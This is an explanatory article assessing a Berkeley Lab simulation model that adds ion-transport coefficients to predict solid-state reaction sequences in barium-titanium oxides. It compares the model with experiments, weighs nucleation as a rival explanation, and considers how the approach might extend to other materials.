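For the last three mixtures, Karan and colleagues plot the energy-only curves but describe them only in general terms. They say that this version often misses the intermediates and major impurities or gets them wrong.

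### Equal amounts of BaO and TiO2

As the simulated 1:1 batch heats up, Ba2TiO4 and BaTiO3 form first. Ba2TiO4 is then replaced by BaTi2O5, which is the main impurity above 1,200 K. Further heating uses up most of the BaTi2O5, leaving nearly pure BaTiO3 with less than 5% BaTi2O5. Without K_D, the same heating leaves only about 70% BaTiO3, and the two impurities peak at similar temperatures instead of one after the other.

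Part of the difference in purity could be because the energy-only run reacts more slowly. The simulation has no real timescale, and the Ba2TiO4 and BaTi2O5 left in that run can still combine to form BaTiO3, so a longer run might have ended purer. The order in which the impurities peaked is better evidence that K_D matters, because those peaks had already passed and a longer run wouldn't change their order.

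The experimental sequence for this mixture comes from several studies. For the early Ba2TiO4, which reached up to 27%, Karan and colleagues cite Beauger, Mutin and Nièpce (1983) and McDermott's team. For BaTi2O5 above 1,200 K, they cite McDermott's team and Bierach's 1988 master's thesis from the Berkeley laboratory. The evidence for the nearly pure product comes from Bondioli and colleagues (1998), who found that the reaction went to completion after more than 100 minutes at 1,300 K. Conditions varied between the studies. For example, Bierach heated the powder in air, while McDermott's team drew a moderate vacuum over the BaCO3 mixture, which helps carbon dioxide escape.

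Karan and colleagues say they used the same heating profiles as the experiments. But the simulated batch reaches 1,500 K, while *Assessing Thermodynamic Selectivity of Solid-State Reactions* reports a maximum of 1,064°C (1,337 K) across the 2023 experiments, and the result from Bondioli's team is for 1,300 K. The higher temperature in the simulation may substitute for a longer heating time, but the simulation and the experiments still reach similar purity at quite different temperatures.

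### What McDermott's team measured

The 2023 results for the conventional recipe do not support the early Ba2TiO4 step. The impurity McDermott and colleagues reported was BaTi2O5, which appeared at about 1,100 K and remained at 1,273 K. Gallant and colleagues counted the Ba2TiO4 in their simulation of this recipe as an error. The new model also forms Ba2TiO4 early, but Karan and colleagues call this excellent agreement and cite the same 2023 study.

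The citation may refer to another recipe in that study, which starts from barium peroxide (BaO2). That run had substantial impurities and reached at most 750 to 800°C (1,023 to 1,073 K), close to the range that Karan and colleagues give for Ba2TiO4. BaO2 turns into BaO when it loses oxygen, so it may resemble the simulated mixture more closely than the carbonate does. McDermott's team did not test BaO itself because it absorbs water and is hard to handle. The 27% figure could also come from Beauger's team. In either case, the BaCO3 run from 2023 supports only the later BaTi2O5 stage.

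Even for that stage, energies offer another explanation. McDermott and colleagues calculate that BaTi2O5 is the most favourable product when TiO2 reacts with BaCO3, but not when it reacts with BaO, the precursor in the simulation. The model may therefore predict the BaTi2O5 impurity correctly, but partly for the wrong reason.

The simulation may have the right first impurity, but experiments contradict the assumption behind its starting temperature. The researchers set s so that the simulated reactions start only above about 1,100 K, where BaCO3 breaks down. However, the experiments they cite had already produced up to 27% Ba2TiO4 at 1,000 to 1,050 K, and BaCO3 reacted at around 600°C (about 870 K) in Lotnyk's thin films.

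McDermott and colleagues point out that each temperature along the tube in the 2023 data is best read as a separate sample held at that temperature, rather than as a stage in one batch's reaction. If one phase is common in the cooler part and another in the hotter part, this suggests that the first turns into the second, but it could also mean that different reactions dominate at different temperatures.

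### One part BaO to five parts TiO2

O'Bryan and Thomson (1975) used this ratio to try to make BaTi5O11. They reacted the mixture at a series of temperatures from 1,250 to 1,500 K and found BaTi5O11, BaTi4O9 and unreacted TiO2.

Below 1,300 K, the simulation first produces about 10% BaTi2O5 and somewhat less BaTiO3. Karan and colleagues call these amounts small, but because most of the formula units in the mixture are TiO2, the two phases would contain about nine-tenths of the barium if both were near 10% at the same time. Most of the barium in the simulation therefore probably passes through phases that the 1975 experiment did not report. A product analysis can easily miss an early intermediate, so this doesn't count against the model, but it leaves the first part of the sequence untested.

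BaTiO3 and BaTi2O5 then turn into BaTi5O11, Ba2Ti9O20 and BaTi4O9. BaTi4O9 peaks at about 15% at 1,500 K and then disappears. The simulation ends with BaTi5O11, Ba2Ti9O20 and leftover TiO2. Two of these three final phases match the experiment, but the simulation has Ba2Ti9O20 where O'Bryan and Thomson found BaTi4O9.

Karan and colleagues suggest that the experiment corresponds to an early stage of the simulation, before much Ba2Ti9O20 had formed. There is some support for this. The observed phases look like an unfinished preparation of BaTi5O11, because the two others can combine to make it:

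BaTi4O9 + TiO2 → BaTi5O11

A later study by O'Bryan and Thomson (1983) also found that Ba2Ti9O20 forms above 1,400 K, consuming BaTi4O9 and TiO2. A longer reaction at those temperatures could well have produced some Ba2Ti9O20.

But the 1975 note does not give the reaction times, so nobody can check whether the experiment was short. Temperature could also explain why the simulated batch produced Ba2Ti9O20, since the scale on the simulation's plot extends to 1,700 K, 200 K above the hottest experiment. Without a reaction time, this comparison is at most weak evidence for or against the model.

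### Two parts BaO to nine parts TiO2

Wu and Wang (1988) recorded much more detail. They heated the powder quickly to about 1,400 K, held it there for three hours, and then heated it at about 1,700 K for six hours. The BaTi5O11 phase grew fastest, followed by BaTi4O9 and then Ba2Ti9O20. Ba2Ti9O20 still became the main product, mostly by consuming the other two.

In the simulation, a little BaTiO3 and BaTi2O5 form first and quickly turn into the same three phases, which rank in the same order by growth speed. BaTi5O11 and BaTi4O9 stop growing during the hold at 1,400 K and decline above that temperature, while Ba2Ti9O20 grows throughout. Below 1,400 K, some unreacted TiO2 and a trace of Ba4Ti13O30 also remain, as Wu and Wang found.

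The predictions match the experiments well. Three phases can grow in six possible orders, so a random guess would get the order right about one time in six. The model also reproduced the later reversal. Wu and Wang explained the reversal differently, with BaTi5O11 acting as a template for the crystal structure of Ba2Ti9O20.

The final product is less clear, because Karan and colleagues describe it in two ways. When presenting the results, they say Wu and Wang obtained Ba2Ti9O20 with BaTi5O11 and BaTi4O9 as impurities. Later, when arguing that ion correlations matter, they say only Ba2Ti9O20 and BaTi4O9 were present.

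The first description is more plausible because the amounts of barium and titanium balance. Ba2Ti9O20 has exactly the same ratio as the starting mixture, and so do equal amounts of the two impurities together:

BaTi5O11 + BaTi4O9 → Ba2Ti9O20

BaTi4O9 alone has too little titanium, so if it were the only impurity, the rest of the titanium would have to be somewhere else, perhaps in unreacted TiO2 or in an amount of BaTi5O11 too small to detect. Which description is right affects how well the simulation matches the impurities, but not how well it matches the main product.

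### One part BaO to two parts TiO2

The comparison with Zhu and West (2010) is the most convincing of the four. Their recipe for BaTi2O5 has three heating steps, which Karan and colleagues put at about 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 K. After the first step, the sample was mostly BaTiO3, although the mixture had twice as much titanium as that compound needs. After the second, it had less BaTiO3 and more BaTi2O5. After the third, it was nearly pure BaTi2O5, with some BaTiO3 and Ba6Ti17O40.

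The simulation goes through the same stages. BaTiO3 dominates in the first step, BaTi2O5 overtakes it in the second, and the final product is BaTi2O5 with traces (below 5%) of the same two impurities. The experiment follows one mixture through several stages, and the first main product is not the one the ratio alone would suggest. The energy-only version appears to miss Ba6Ti17O40, which Karan and colleagues label only once in their plots for this mixture.

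The two impurities occur together for a simple reason. When BaTi2O5 breaks down, it gives both:

11 BaTi2O5 → 5 BaTiO3 + Ba6Ti17O40

The temperatures are harder to reconcile. McDermott's team also used Zhu and West's work as a guide for making the BaTi2O5 precursor. According to *Assessing Thermodynamic Selectivity of Solid-State Reactions*, they heated the powder at 900°C for five hours, reground it, and heated it at 1,220 to 1,225°C (about 1,495 K) for 24 hours. The product was mostly pure, with about 3% Ba6Ti17O40 and a little unreacted BaCO3. They report that BaTi2O5 is stable only between about 1,220 and 1,230°C (1,493 to 1,503 K).

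Karan and colleagues cite the same paper by Zhu and West but put the last heating step at about 1,400 K. They also say that BaTiO3 and Ba6Ti17O40 are the stable phases above 1,473 K. This conflicts with the account from McDermott's team, in which BaTi2O5 is stable at 1,495 K rather than breaking down. If McDermott's team is right, the simulation produces nearly pure BaTi2O5 about 95 K below the temperature at which it is stable. That could still happen in a real furnace if BaTi2O5 forms faster than it breaks down, but it would differ from the result Karan and colleagues describe.

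It would also be hard to reproduce either account at higher temperatures with the model. Karan and colleagues say their convex hull keeps the same shape, including the relative energies of the phases, at every temperature they consider, so in their model BaTi2O5 can't be stable at one temperature and unstable at another. The problem doesn't arise in the simulation because it stops at 1,400 K. Zhu and West found that longer heating above that temperature increased both impurities, so simulating that treatment would be a useful test.

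### Leaving out the correlations between ions

According to the study's title, ion correlations explain which products form. To test their effect, the researchers repeated all four simulations using only self-diffusion, which treats each ion as if it moved independently. In the supplement to the preprint, Karan and colleagues describe the final products as "qualitatively very similar" to those of the full model. In the article, they conclude that self-diffusion captures most of the kinetic effects.

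The main differences are in the early stages. At the conventional 1:1 ratio, the version without correlations does not form Ba4Ti13O30, while the full model produces a trace of it. Bierach reported this phase early in the conventional reaction, so the full model is closer to the experiment. But the full model does not account well for BaTi4O9, which Bierach also reported at that stage, because it produces this phase mainly in mixtures with more titanium, such as 1:2.

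At 2:9, including the correlations reduces the amount of Ba-rich intermediates early on, which agrees with Wu and Wang. The atomic simulations would lead one to expect this, because in them the correlations slow barium most in the Ba-rich layers.

The correlations also change the amounts of two Ti-rich products. Without them, the 1:5 simulation gives more Ba2Ti9O20 and less BaTi5O11, and the 2:9 simulation does the opposite. Both changes move the results away from the experiments, since O'Bryan and Thomson reported no Ba2Ti9O20 at 1:5, and it was the main product at 2:9. However, Karan and colleagues also support their case at 2:9 by saying that the final product contained no BaTi5O11, which is the less plausible of their two descriptions.

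The self-diffusion version also removes both the correlations between ions of the same kind, such as barium with barium, and the cross terms that link barium to titanium, so the test can't show which of them produces the trace of Ba4Ti13O30. A third set of runs that removed only the cross terms would help. Repeating the simulations with the cross terms varied within their large uncertainties would show whether the trace is a reliable prediction.

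These runs suggest that including diffusion matters much more than including correlations, although the paper's title implies a larger role for correlations. At 1:1, leaving out diffusion altogether lowers the final BaTiO3 from nearly 100% to about 70%, while leaving out only the correlations has little effect on the final product.

### Three temperature regimes

By comparing the simulations with and without K_D, Karan and colleagues divide the reactions into three temperature ranges:

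| Temperature | Name | What controls the product |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,100 K | Activation-controlled | Ions move slowly in every phase, so products with a large driving force and a suitable ratio of barium to titanium have the advantage |
| 1,100 to 1,700 K | Kinetics-controlled | Ions move much faster in some phases than in others, which favours those phases among products with similar energies |
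| Above 1,700 K | Thermodynamics-controlled | Ions move quickly in every phase, so the batch approaches the most stable mixture for its overall ratio |

Most of the heating in the four recipes falls in the middle range. K_D also differs most between phases there, so whether Ba2TiO4 or BaTi2O5 forms, for example, depends on K_D as well as their energies. In titanium-rich mixtures, BaTiO3 and BaTi2O5 form at the lower temperatures because they combine a fairly large driving force with fast-moving ions. Phases with even more titanium replace them as the temperature rises.

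The general idea is reasonable, and the researchers note that it agrees with existing theories of how solids react. The exact boundaries have less support. The lower boundary is also the starting temperature that the researchers set through s, so it may reflect that choice rather than a real change in behaviour. They had usable K_D values at only one temperature below it, 1,000 K.

The upper boundary is based mainly on the calculations at 1,750 K, where K_D levels off at a similar value for most of the Ti-rich phases. K_D was still rising at 1,500 K, the next temperature down, so the change could begin anywhere between those two temperatures. The experiments provide little evidence about this range either, because only the 2:9 recipe reaches about 1,700 K and none goes higher.

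The simulated products also don't fully fit the description of the hottest range. Karan and colleagues say that BaTi5O11 and Ba2Ti9O20 are the most favourable mixture for the 1:5 and 2:9 recipes. For both to remain at equilibrium, however, the batch would need more than 4.5 but fewer than 5 titanium atoms for each barium. The two recipes are exactly at those limits, so if both compounds are stable, the 1:5 batch should end as BaTi5O11 alone and the 2:9 batch as Ba2Ti9O20 alone.

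The 1:5 simulation instead ends with both compounds and some TiO2. These could still react:

Ba2Ti9O20 + TiO2 → 2 BaTi5O11

If that reaction releases energy, the batch has not reached equilibrium. If it absorbs energy, BaTi5O11 is unstable and should break down into the other two. In either case, the simulation approaches equilibrium in the hottest range but stops before it reaches the most stable mixture, probably because the remaining energy differences are small and the last reactions have low scores.

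### Was the full sequence correct?

In Berkeley Lab's announcement, Persson said that "the model was correct for the full sequence of events," including intermediates, final products and impurities. This is fair for the 1:2 comparison, at least for the order of the phases, and reasonable for 2:9. At 1:1, the sequence is correct only if one combines several experiments done under different conditions. At 1:5, the claim is too strong, because the simulation ends with a phase that the chemists did not report, and there are no data on the early intermediates.

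"Correct" also refers mostly to order and trend. The researchers plot only simulated curves and give no overall measure of error. Where they quote an experimental amount, such as the 27% Ba2TiO4, they don't state the simulated amount. The four comparisons therefore don't show how far off the predicted amounts usually are, which a chemist who needs a product with less than 1% impurity would want to know.

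The improvement over the energy-only version is good evidence that ion movement was a missing factor. But Karan's team already knew that the older model was biased towards Ba-rich phases in these oxides, so the improvement is weaker evidence about other materials.

The researchers also knew the results of all the experiments when they set s and decided which point in a simulation to compare with which measurement. A blind test would be more convincing. For example, the team could publish the simulated sequence for BaO and TiO2 mixed at 1:3, then heat the powder and measure the amount of each phase at recorded times. That ratio falls between Ba6Ti17O40 and Ba4Ti13O30, so it doesn't point to a single final compound.

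## Whether nucleation decides the product instead

K_D measures how fast ions can supply a crystal that has already started growing. In the grid simulation, any of the nine phases can appear at a contact as soon as the program draws a reaction that makes it. In a real powder, a phase can grow only after a first tiny crystal of it forms, a step called nucleation. If nucleation is much easier for some phases than others, it could determine the product before ion speed has much effect.

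### The cost of starting a crystal

A new crystal releases energy in proportion to its volume, but creating its surface costs energy. For a sphere of radius r, the total change in free energy is

ΔG(r) = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g

where γ is the energy of the surface per unit area and g is the free energy released per unit volume. At first the surface term is larger, so a very small crystal tends to dissolve again. Once the radius passes 2γ/g, further growth lowers the energy. The energy at that radius is the nucleation barrier:

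ΔG* = 16πγ³ / (3g²)

This ΔG* is a real energy, unlike the number with the same symbol in the reaction score. Halving the surface energy cuts the barrier to an eighth, while halving the driving force makes it four times as high. New crystals then form at the rate

J = A exp(−ΔG*/kT)

The exponential is the rate factor, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A depends on how often atoms attach to the nucleus.

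Most crystals start on an existing surface. If a new phase has atoms in nearly the same positions as an existing crystal, it can grow on that crystal with a low-energy boundary between them. This is called templating, and it lowers γ. A poor fit raises γ or strains the new crystal, and the strain reduces the driving force.

### The case for nucleation

Aykol, Montoya and Hummelshøj (2021), in *Rational Solid-State Synthesis Routes for Inorganic Materials*, turned this idea into a method for planning recipes. They treat the starting powders as catalysts on which the product nucleates. They take reaction energies from databases and roughly estimate interfacial energies from the similarity between the crystal structures. The method is used to find recipes with a low nucleation barrier and few competing products. BaTiO3 was one of their examples.

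In 1988, Wu and Wang proposed a more specific explanation for their 2:9 experiment. As Karan and colleagues describe it, the proposal is that Ba2Ti9O20 forms above 1,373 K only when BaTi5O11 is present as a template that lowers the interfacial and strain energies.

*Effect of Al2O3 and Bi2O3 on the formation mechanism of Sn-doped Ba2Ti9O20* provides some evidence for a barrier of this kind. Adding bismuth oxide, which melts above 830°C, made the compound form much more readily because the reactants could migrate through the liquid. But the study concluded that migration was not the only limit on the reaction, and that stress along the crystal's layers created a high energy barrier. K_D does not include such a barrier. The samples contained tin, though, which may have changed the barrier.

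Chemists can also use templating on purpose. *Unveiling phase evolution of complex oxides toward precise solid-state synthesis* (2025) proposes adding an "inducer" to the powder, which produces intermediates whose structure guides the reaction towards the target.

### Estimates for the barium-titanium oxides

Karan's team applied Aykol and colleagues' method to its own nine products at 1,500 K. The preprint's supplement doesn't give a unit for the barriers, but treating them as electronvolts reproduces its rate factors. The supplement rounds the smallest factors to zero, so the table below gives values calculated from the barriers.

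| Product | Barrier from BaO + TiO2 (eV) | Rate factor from BaO + TiO2 | Barrier from BaCO3 + TiO2 (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaTiO3 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| BaTi2O5 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 2.39 |
| Ba2TiO4 | 1.09 | 0.0002 | 1.74 |
| BaTi4O9 | 1.58 | 5 × 10^-6 | 6.14 |
| Ba3TiO5 | 1.81 | 8 × 10^-7 | 0.90 |
| BaTi5O11 | 5.88 | 2 × 10^-20 | 23.76 |
| Ba6Ti17O40 | 6.27 | 9 × 10^-22 | 28.41 |
| Ba4Ti13O30 | 6.74 | 2 × 10^-23 | 44.20 |
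| Ba2Ti9O20 | 8.77 | 3 × 10^-30 | 39.29 |

At 1,500 K, kT is 0.129 eV. The rate factor is therefore exp(−0.0435/0.129) = 0.71 for BaTiO3 and exp(−1.0888/0.129) = 0.0002 for Ba2TiO4, so BaTiO3 should start forming about 3,000 times as readily. If the barriers stayed the same at 1,000 K, close to the temperature at which chemists have found Ba2TiO4, the ratio would be nearly 200,000.

Yet Ba2TiO4 often appears early, which Karan and colleagues say this approach cannot explain. The table also lists an estimated barrier for BaTi5O11 that is more than 4 eV higher than the one for BaTi4O9, although BaTi5O11 grew faster in Wu and Wang's experiment. With BaCO3 as the barium source, Ba3TiO5 has the second-lowest barrier, but it is the only product that chemists have not seen form in these reactions.

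### How much the estimates can show

The barriers are very sensitive to the surface energy, which the method can only approximate. If the true surface energy for Ba2TiO4 were 20% lower than the estimate, its rate factor would be about 60 times as high. If it were half the estimate, the advantage of BaTiO3 would shrink from a factor of 3,000 to a factor of about two.

The lowest barriers also imply impossibly small nuclei. In the classical theory, the barrier equals half the energy released per atom times the number of atoms in the critical nucleus. With the driving forces that McDermott and colleagues calculated at 800°C, the critical nucleus has about seven atoms for Ba2TiO4, which is a single formula unit, and about a third of an atom for BaTiO3. A surface energy has little meaning at that size, so the barriers are better used as a rough ranking than to predict rates.

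Even a 3,000-fold difference may not affect the product much if both phases nucleate quickly. Atoms in a solid vibrate roughly 10^13 times a second. Suppose only one vibration in 10,000 counts as an attempt to form a nucleus. At a rate factor of 0.0002, a single site would still produce a Ba2TiO4 nucleus within about five microseconds. Both phases would then start forming almost immediately, and growth would determine how much of each the powder contains. This supports the decision by Karan's team to focus on diffusion, at least for these two phases.

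Where high barriers make nucleation slow enough to matter, a fairly small error in a barrier could cancel the effect that the Berkeley model adds. At 1,500 K, a difference of 0.3 eV between two barriers changes the rate factor tenfold, about as much as K_D differs between the Ti-rich and Ba-rich phases.

The comparison is also unfair because the table covers only the first contact, between the starting powders, whereas the Berkeley simulation follows a chain of contacts. Much of the simulated Ba2TiO4 may come from BaO touching BaTiO3, and a nucleation model could produce it in the same way. The team could test this by replacing K_D with the rate factor in ReactCA's score and running the four recipes again. The researchers write in the preprint's supplement that they tried the method as a way to bring nucleation into the score, but they report only the table.

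### The reply to the templating proposal

For Ba2Ti9O20, Karan and colleagues argue that their 2:9 simulation reproduces the order in which the three Ti-rich phases grow, even though it does not account for structural similarity. They also argue that templating is not needed to explain the absence of Ba2Ti9O20 at lower temperatures because, according to a published phase diagram, it is stable only above 1,373 K.

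The first argument shows that the trend can arise without templating, but it doesn't rule templating out. Once BaTi5O11 and BaTi4O9 hold most of the barium, Ba2Ti9O20 can only grow by consuming them, whether or not one of them also serves as a template. The table of barriers doesn't test Wu and Wang's idea either, because it estimates nucleation on the starting powders, not on BaTi5O11. If anything, a barrier of 8.8 eV suggests that Ba2Ti9O20 would need some other surface to start on.

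The second argument is stronger, since no template can make a phase form where it is unstable relative to its surroundings. It also explains the lower temperature limit without relying on diffusion. But that limit comes from the phase diagram, not from the model, whose convex hull has the same shape at every temperature. Karan's team says Ba2Ti9O20 appears late in the simulation because its driving force is modest. They also say McDermott's experiments were too short to produce it, but those experiments reached only 1,337 K, below the stability limit, so a longer run should not have helped.

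The reply is evidence against one way of estimating nucleation in one family of oxides. The researchers accept that structural similarity is useful for topochemical reactions, in which much of the original crystal framework survives. They expect their model to do better when the reactants change structure substantially or break down entirely. The boundary between these cases isn't obvious in advance. Lotnyk's aligned BaTiO3 crystals, for example, suggest that some order can carry over even when TiO2 reacts with a barium compound.

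### Different crystals with the same composition

Titanium dioxide (TiO2) is a clearer case in which K_D cannot decide the outcome. Anatase, rutile and brookite are polymorphs, with the same composition but different crystal structures. Since K_D comes from a disordered box, all three would get the same value. One can also turn into another without any atom travelling far.

*An Investigation in the Kinetic Persistence of TiO2 Polymorphs* (Gallant, Mrdjenovich and Persson, 2026) examines how hard such changes are, to find out why chemists never see some polymorphs that, according to calculations, should be able to persist.

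The program represents each crystal structure as a list of whole numbers and connects it to structures that differ by a small stretch of the lattice or a small shift of the atoms. It sets an energy ceiling and searches this network for a route between two polymorphs that never exceeds it. When it finds one, it lowers the ceiling below the highest point on that route and searches again. The lowest ceiling at which it still finds a route gives an upper limit on the energy barrier between the polymorphs. A learned potential supplies the millions of energies this requires.

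Three of the eight titanium dioxide polymorphs compared had barriers of only 39 to 53 meV per atom to transforming into anatase. Two of these are known from high-pressure experiments, and chemists have never reported the third. The barrier between rutile and anatase was 227 meV per atom, which fits with both persisting at room temperature. Brookite had a barrier of 460 meV per atom on the direct route to rutile, but only 106 and 96 meV per atom on the two steps of a route through columbite, another high-pressure form.

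The researchers put the uncertainty at roughly 50 meV per atom, as large as the lowest barriers, and interpret the results qualitatively. The search also performed poorly on crystals with 24 atoms in the repeating unit. It found a barrier of 1,316 meV per atom between brookite and anatase, compared with 73 and 320 in earlier studies. Real crystals more often change by nucleation and growth than by shifting all their atoms together, so these barriers indicate how difficult a change is but not how fast it happens.

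Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Oxygen stoichiometry directs rutile-anatase phase selection through kinetic control of nucleation*, calculated nucleation itself, starting from disordered titanium oxide. Rutile is the more stable phase throughout the temperature range they examined, but anatase nucleated more readily when nearly all the oxygen was in place. As the oxygen content fell towards TiO1.94, where 3% of the oxygen is missing, rutile became the phase that nucleated more readily. This agrees with the general trend in experiments, though experiments control the oxygen pressure, which doesn't translate directly into a composition.

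In their simulations at 1,500 K, a partly ordered shell about 5 ångströms thick surrounded an anatase nucleus. Atoms had to enter this shell before joining the crystal, so the researchers included the rate of that exchange in A. Nucleation and ion movement therefore partly overlap as explanations, because ions have to reach a nucleus too. Lee and colleagues warn that their rates describe which crystal starts more easily, and that the final product depends on later growth.

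Nucleation has more influence in thin films because ions have little distance to cover. In *Precursor-Dependent Energetics as a Predictive Principle for Polymorph Selection in Thin Films* (2026), a titanium source whose reaction releases 240 meV per atom produced anatase, while one that releases 140 meV per atom produced rutile. For the same surface energy, the larger driving force makes the nucleation barrier about three times lower. The study attributes the anatase to this lower barrier, but two precursors are limited evidence for a general rule. Karan and colleagues accept that nucleation helps predict the first phase to form in a thin film, but argue that it doesn't determine the mix of products in a powder, where ions must keep crossing a thickening layer.

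### An experiment to separate the explanations

Mixing the elements much more finely than powders allow can reduce the effect of diffusion. Lu, Burkhart and Schrader, in *Sol‐Gel Process for the Preparation of Ba2Ti9O20 and BaTi5O11*, did this by combining barium and titanium compounds in a liquid and drying the result to a gel. After four hours at 700°C (973 K), the 1:5 gel had formed BaTi5O11. O'Bryan and Thomson's powder experiments with the same ratio started at 1,250 K. The comparison suggests that slow diffusion is a large part of what hinders BaTi5O11 from forming in a powder.

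The 2:9 gel gave BaTi5O11 and BaTi2O5 at 700°C, but no Ba2Ti9O20. Long diffusion distances can't explain its absence. A nucleation barrier could, but so could the stability limit, since 700°C is far below 1,373 K (1,100°C).

A better test would add seeds above that limit. Chemists could prepare two identical 2:9 powders, mix a small amount of very fine Ba2Ti9O20 into one, and heat both at 1,400 K while taking X-ray measurements about every minute. The seeds would let Ba2Ti9O20 grow without nucleating first and leave the distances between the other grains almost unchanged. If Ba2Ti9O20 grows much sooner in the seeded powder, nucleation was delaying it. If its growth over time is nearly the same in both powders, ion transport is the better explanation. Repeating the test with BaTi5O11 seeds would check Wu and Wang's proposal, if the chemists allow for the small change in the overall ratio.

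Comparing grains of different sizes would help show whether diffusion or nucleation limits the rate at which Ba2TiO4 and BaTiO3 form. If diffusion through the layer limits the rate, growth should begin immediately, and grains ten times as large should take about a hundred times as long to react to the same degree. Slow nucleation would instead delay the first crystals, as happens when BaTi2O5 breaks down, and that delay should depend much less on grain size.

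## Extending the model beyond barium and titanium

Berkeley Lab plans to train and demonstrate the model on other classes of solids, and eventually to build one general model for almost any solid. A simulation takes minutes, but it is only the last stage of the calculation. The earlier stages take much more computing, and the researchers would have to repeat most of them for each new set of elements.

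### What "minutes" covers

Ten minutes is plausible for the grid simulation of a powder batch. A few million steps in that time would be several thousand a second, and in each step the program mostly looks up scores it has already calculated. Berkeley Lab doesn't say what computer this needs, or whether the ten minutes includes the repeat runs that the researchers average.

Before anyone can run the grid, each of the nine products needs a value of K_D. Karan and colleagues simulated nine compositions at five temperatures, from five starting arrangements each:

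9 × 5 × 5 = 225 runs

Each run lasted five nanoseconds, for a total of 1.1 microseconds of simulated motion, or 1.1 billion time steps. The 45 runs at 750 K were unusable.

The team first had to train the potential on data that included at least 12 main DFT runs of 20,000 steps each, or 240,000 steps in total. Doing the 225 runs with DFT as well would have taken nearly 5,000 times as many steps. The researchers used a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre but don't state the total computing time in the article.

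This work is finished for barium-titanium oxides, so a chemist who changes the ratio of BaO to TiO2 or the heating schedule can reuse the results and rerun only the grid. Changing the precursors is harder. BaCl2 and Na2TiO3 made BaTiO3 with few impurities in McDermott's experiments, but the potential was not trained on the sodium and chlorine they contain.

### What a new set of elements needs

The work grows quickly with the number of elements. The YMnO3 recipe that Gallant and colleagues simulated with energies alone involves yttrium, manganese, chlorine, lithium, carbon and oxygen. The potential has to describe every kind of atom pair, including pairs of the same element, and the number of kinds rises from six for three elements to 21 for six. Each possible phase also needs its own 25 runs, so a system with 40 phases would need 1,000.

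Some of those runs might also have to be longer. Karan and colleagues expect the links between different kinds of ion to matter more when compounds exchange ions, as BaCl2 and Na2TiO3 do. The coefficients for those links already have the largest uncertainties.

Manganese causes two further problems. Its charge can change, which the formula for K_D doesn't account for. The team's DFT runs ignored electron spin, which is reasonable for barium-titanium oxides but often gives wrong energies for magnetic elements such as manganese, iron and cobalt. Many battery cathodes contain these elements, so modeling them would require different DFT settings as well as a better formula.

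The scaling factor, s, would also need a new justification, because most other recipes contain no BaCO3 to set the starting temperature. The team could test the model by keeping the same s and checking whether the simulated reactions start at sensible temperatures. It could instead fit s to an experiment each time, but that would make the model less predictive.

A chemist can already run ReactCA on other materials without K_D, because Karan's team kept the new score compatible with the old one, but the simulation then has the weaknesses that Gallant's team found. Simulating phases that have a K_D together with phases that don't would be risky unless the two kinds of score are on the same scale, since K_D can change a score by orders of magnitude.

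The easiest system to model next would contain elements with fixed charges, form ordered phases already in the Materials Project, and have precursors that don't turn to gas. It should also have several products close in energy, because otherwise K_D would have little effect on which one forms. The oxides of calcium and aluminium might work, since both metals keep their charges and form several compounds together.

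### Data for a general model

Berkeley Lab says the team plans to use large kinetics datasets to train a foundation model, meaning one trained on data broad enough that users can apply it to many different materials. The announcement doesn't specify what this model would predict. It could be a potential that covers most elements, which would remove the training step but still require 25 runs per phase. Or it could predict the transport coefficients directly from the temperature and a phase's composition, which would remove the runs too but would first require a very large number of training examples.

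The barium-titanium study provides only 36 examples, from nine compositions at the four usable temperatures. The largest related collection is in *The ab initio amorphous materials database* by Zheng, Sivonxay and colleagues (2024), who include Gallant, McDermott and Persson. The team used DFT to simulate 5,120 compositions, covering 79 elements, as liquids at 5,000 K, and also simulated a smaller selection at 1,000 to 2,500 K.

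Zheng and colleagues used the data to train simple models that predict how fast lithium moves. The best single predictor was how strongly, on average, the pure elements in a material bind their atoms. Lithium moves more slowly when this binding is stronger. It also tends to move faster among larger negative ions, such as in sulfides rather than oxides.

This shows that a model can learn ion speeds from composition, at least for lithium, which is in 3,533 of the 5,120 materials. There is less reason to expect the same accuracy for barium or titanium, whose ions have higher charges and for which there are fewer examples. The models also predict only how individual lithium ions move, not how different ions affect each other. That may be acceptable at first, since self-diffusion alone captured most of the kinetic effects in the barium-titanium simulations.

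Temperature is a bigger problem. With an energy barrier of 1 electronvolt, ions move about 1,000 times more slowly at 1,250 K than at 5,000 K. An error of 0.3 electronvolts in that barrier would change the speed extrapolated to 1,250 K about eightfold, nearly as much as the difference in K_D between Ti-rich and Ba-rich phases. The lower-temperature runs are therefore more useful for synthesis, but there are fewer of them.

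Running Karan's full procedure on all 5,120 compositions would take 128,000 simulations totaling 640 microseconds of simulated motion, nearly 600 times as much as the barium-titanium study. A general potential could make this feasible, but only if it is accurate for disordered materials.

### How well potentials handle disordered layers

General potentials are useful starting points, but researchers can't yet rely on them for disordered layers without further checks. According to a chapter on learned potentials in the collection by Dale and colleagues, general potentials are still less accurate and less robust than those made for one system. They usually need fine-tuning, which means further training on DFT data for the material being studied. Fine-tuning takes much less data than training from scratch, so it could still greatly reduce the preparation for each new set of elements.

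Most benchmarks test crystals close to their most stable arrangement. Li, Karan and Persson argue in their chapter that these benchmarks are a poor guide to how a potential will perform at reacting interfaces, where atoms are hot and far from those arrangements. A potential can score well on them and still fail in a long simulation, with atoms suddenly flying apart at unphysical speeds. The researchers recommend smoothing the repulsion between atoms at very short distances and adding high-temperature DFT data to the training set.

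They also want potentials to include charge explicitly, but researchers don't agree on how to divide a material's electrons among its atoms. One recent method instead learns charge-like quantities from energies and forces, but according to the chapter, it still needs large-scale testing.

Ding, Zichi and colleagues (2025), in *Coupled reaction and diffusion governing interface evolution in solid-state batteries*, show how badly a potential can fail on products missing from its training data. They simulated lithium metal touching Li6PS5Cl, a solid battery electrolyte, at room temperature. An early version of their potential had errors of up to 331 meV per atom for the expected products, more than the driving force for making Ba2TiO4 from BaO and TiO2. Adding 300 DFT snapshots of those products to the training data reduced the errors to below 3 meV per atom.

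A chemist can add expected products to the training data, but unexpected ones are harder to include. In a simulation of 21,120 atoms, Ding and colleagues found a crystal, Li2S0.72P0.14Cl0.14, in which sulfur, phosphorus and chlorine randomly occupy the same kind of site. Earlier predictions from energies alone had listed Li2S, Li3P and LiCl instead. ReactCA could not have found this crystal either, because it can form only the ordered phases on its list.

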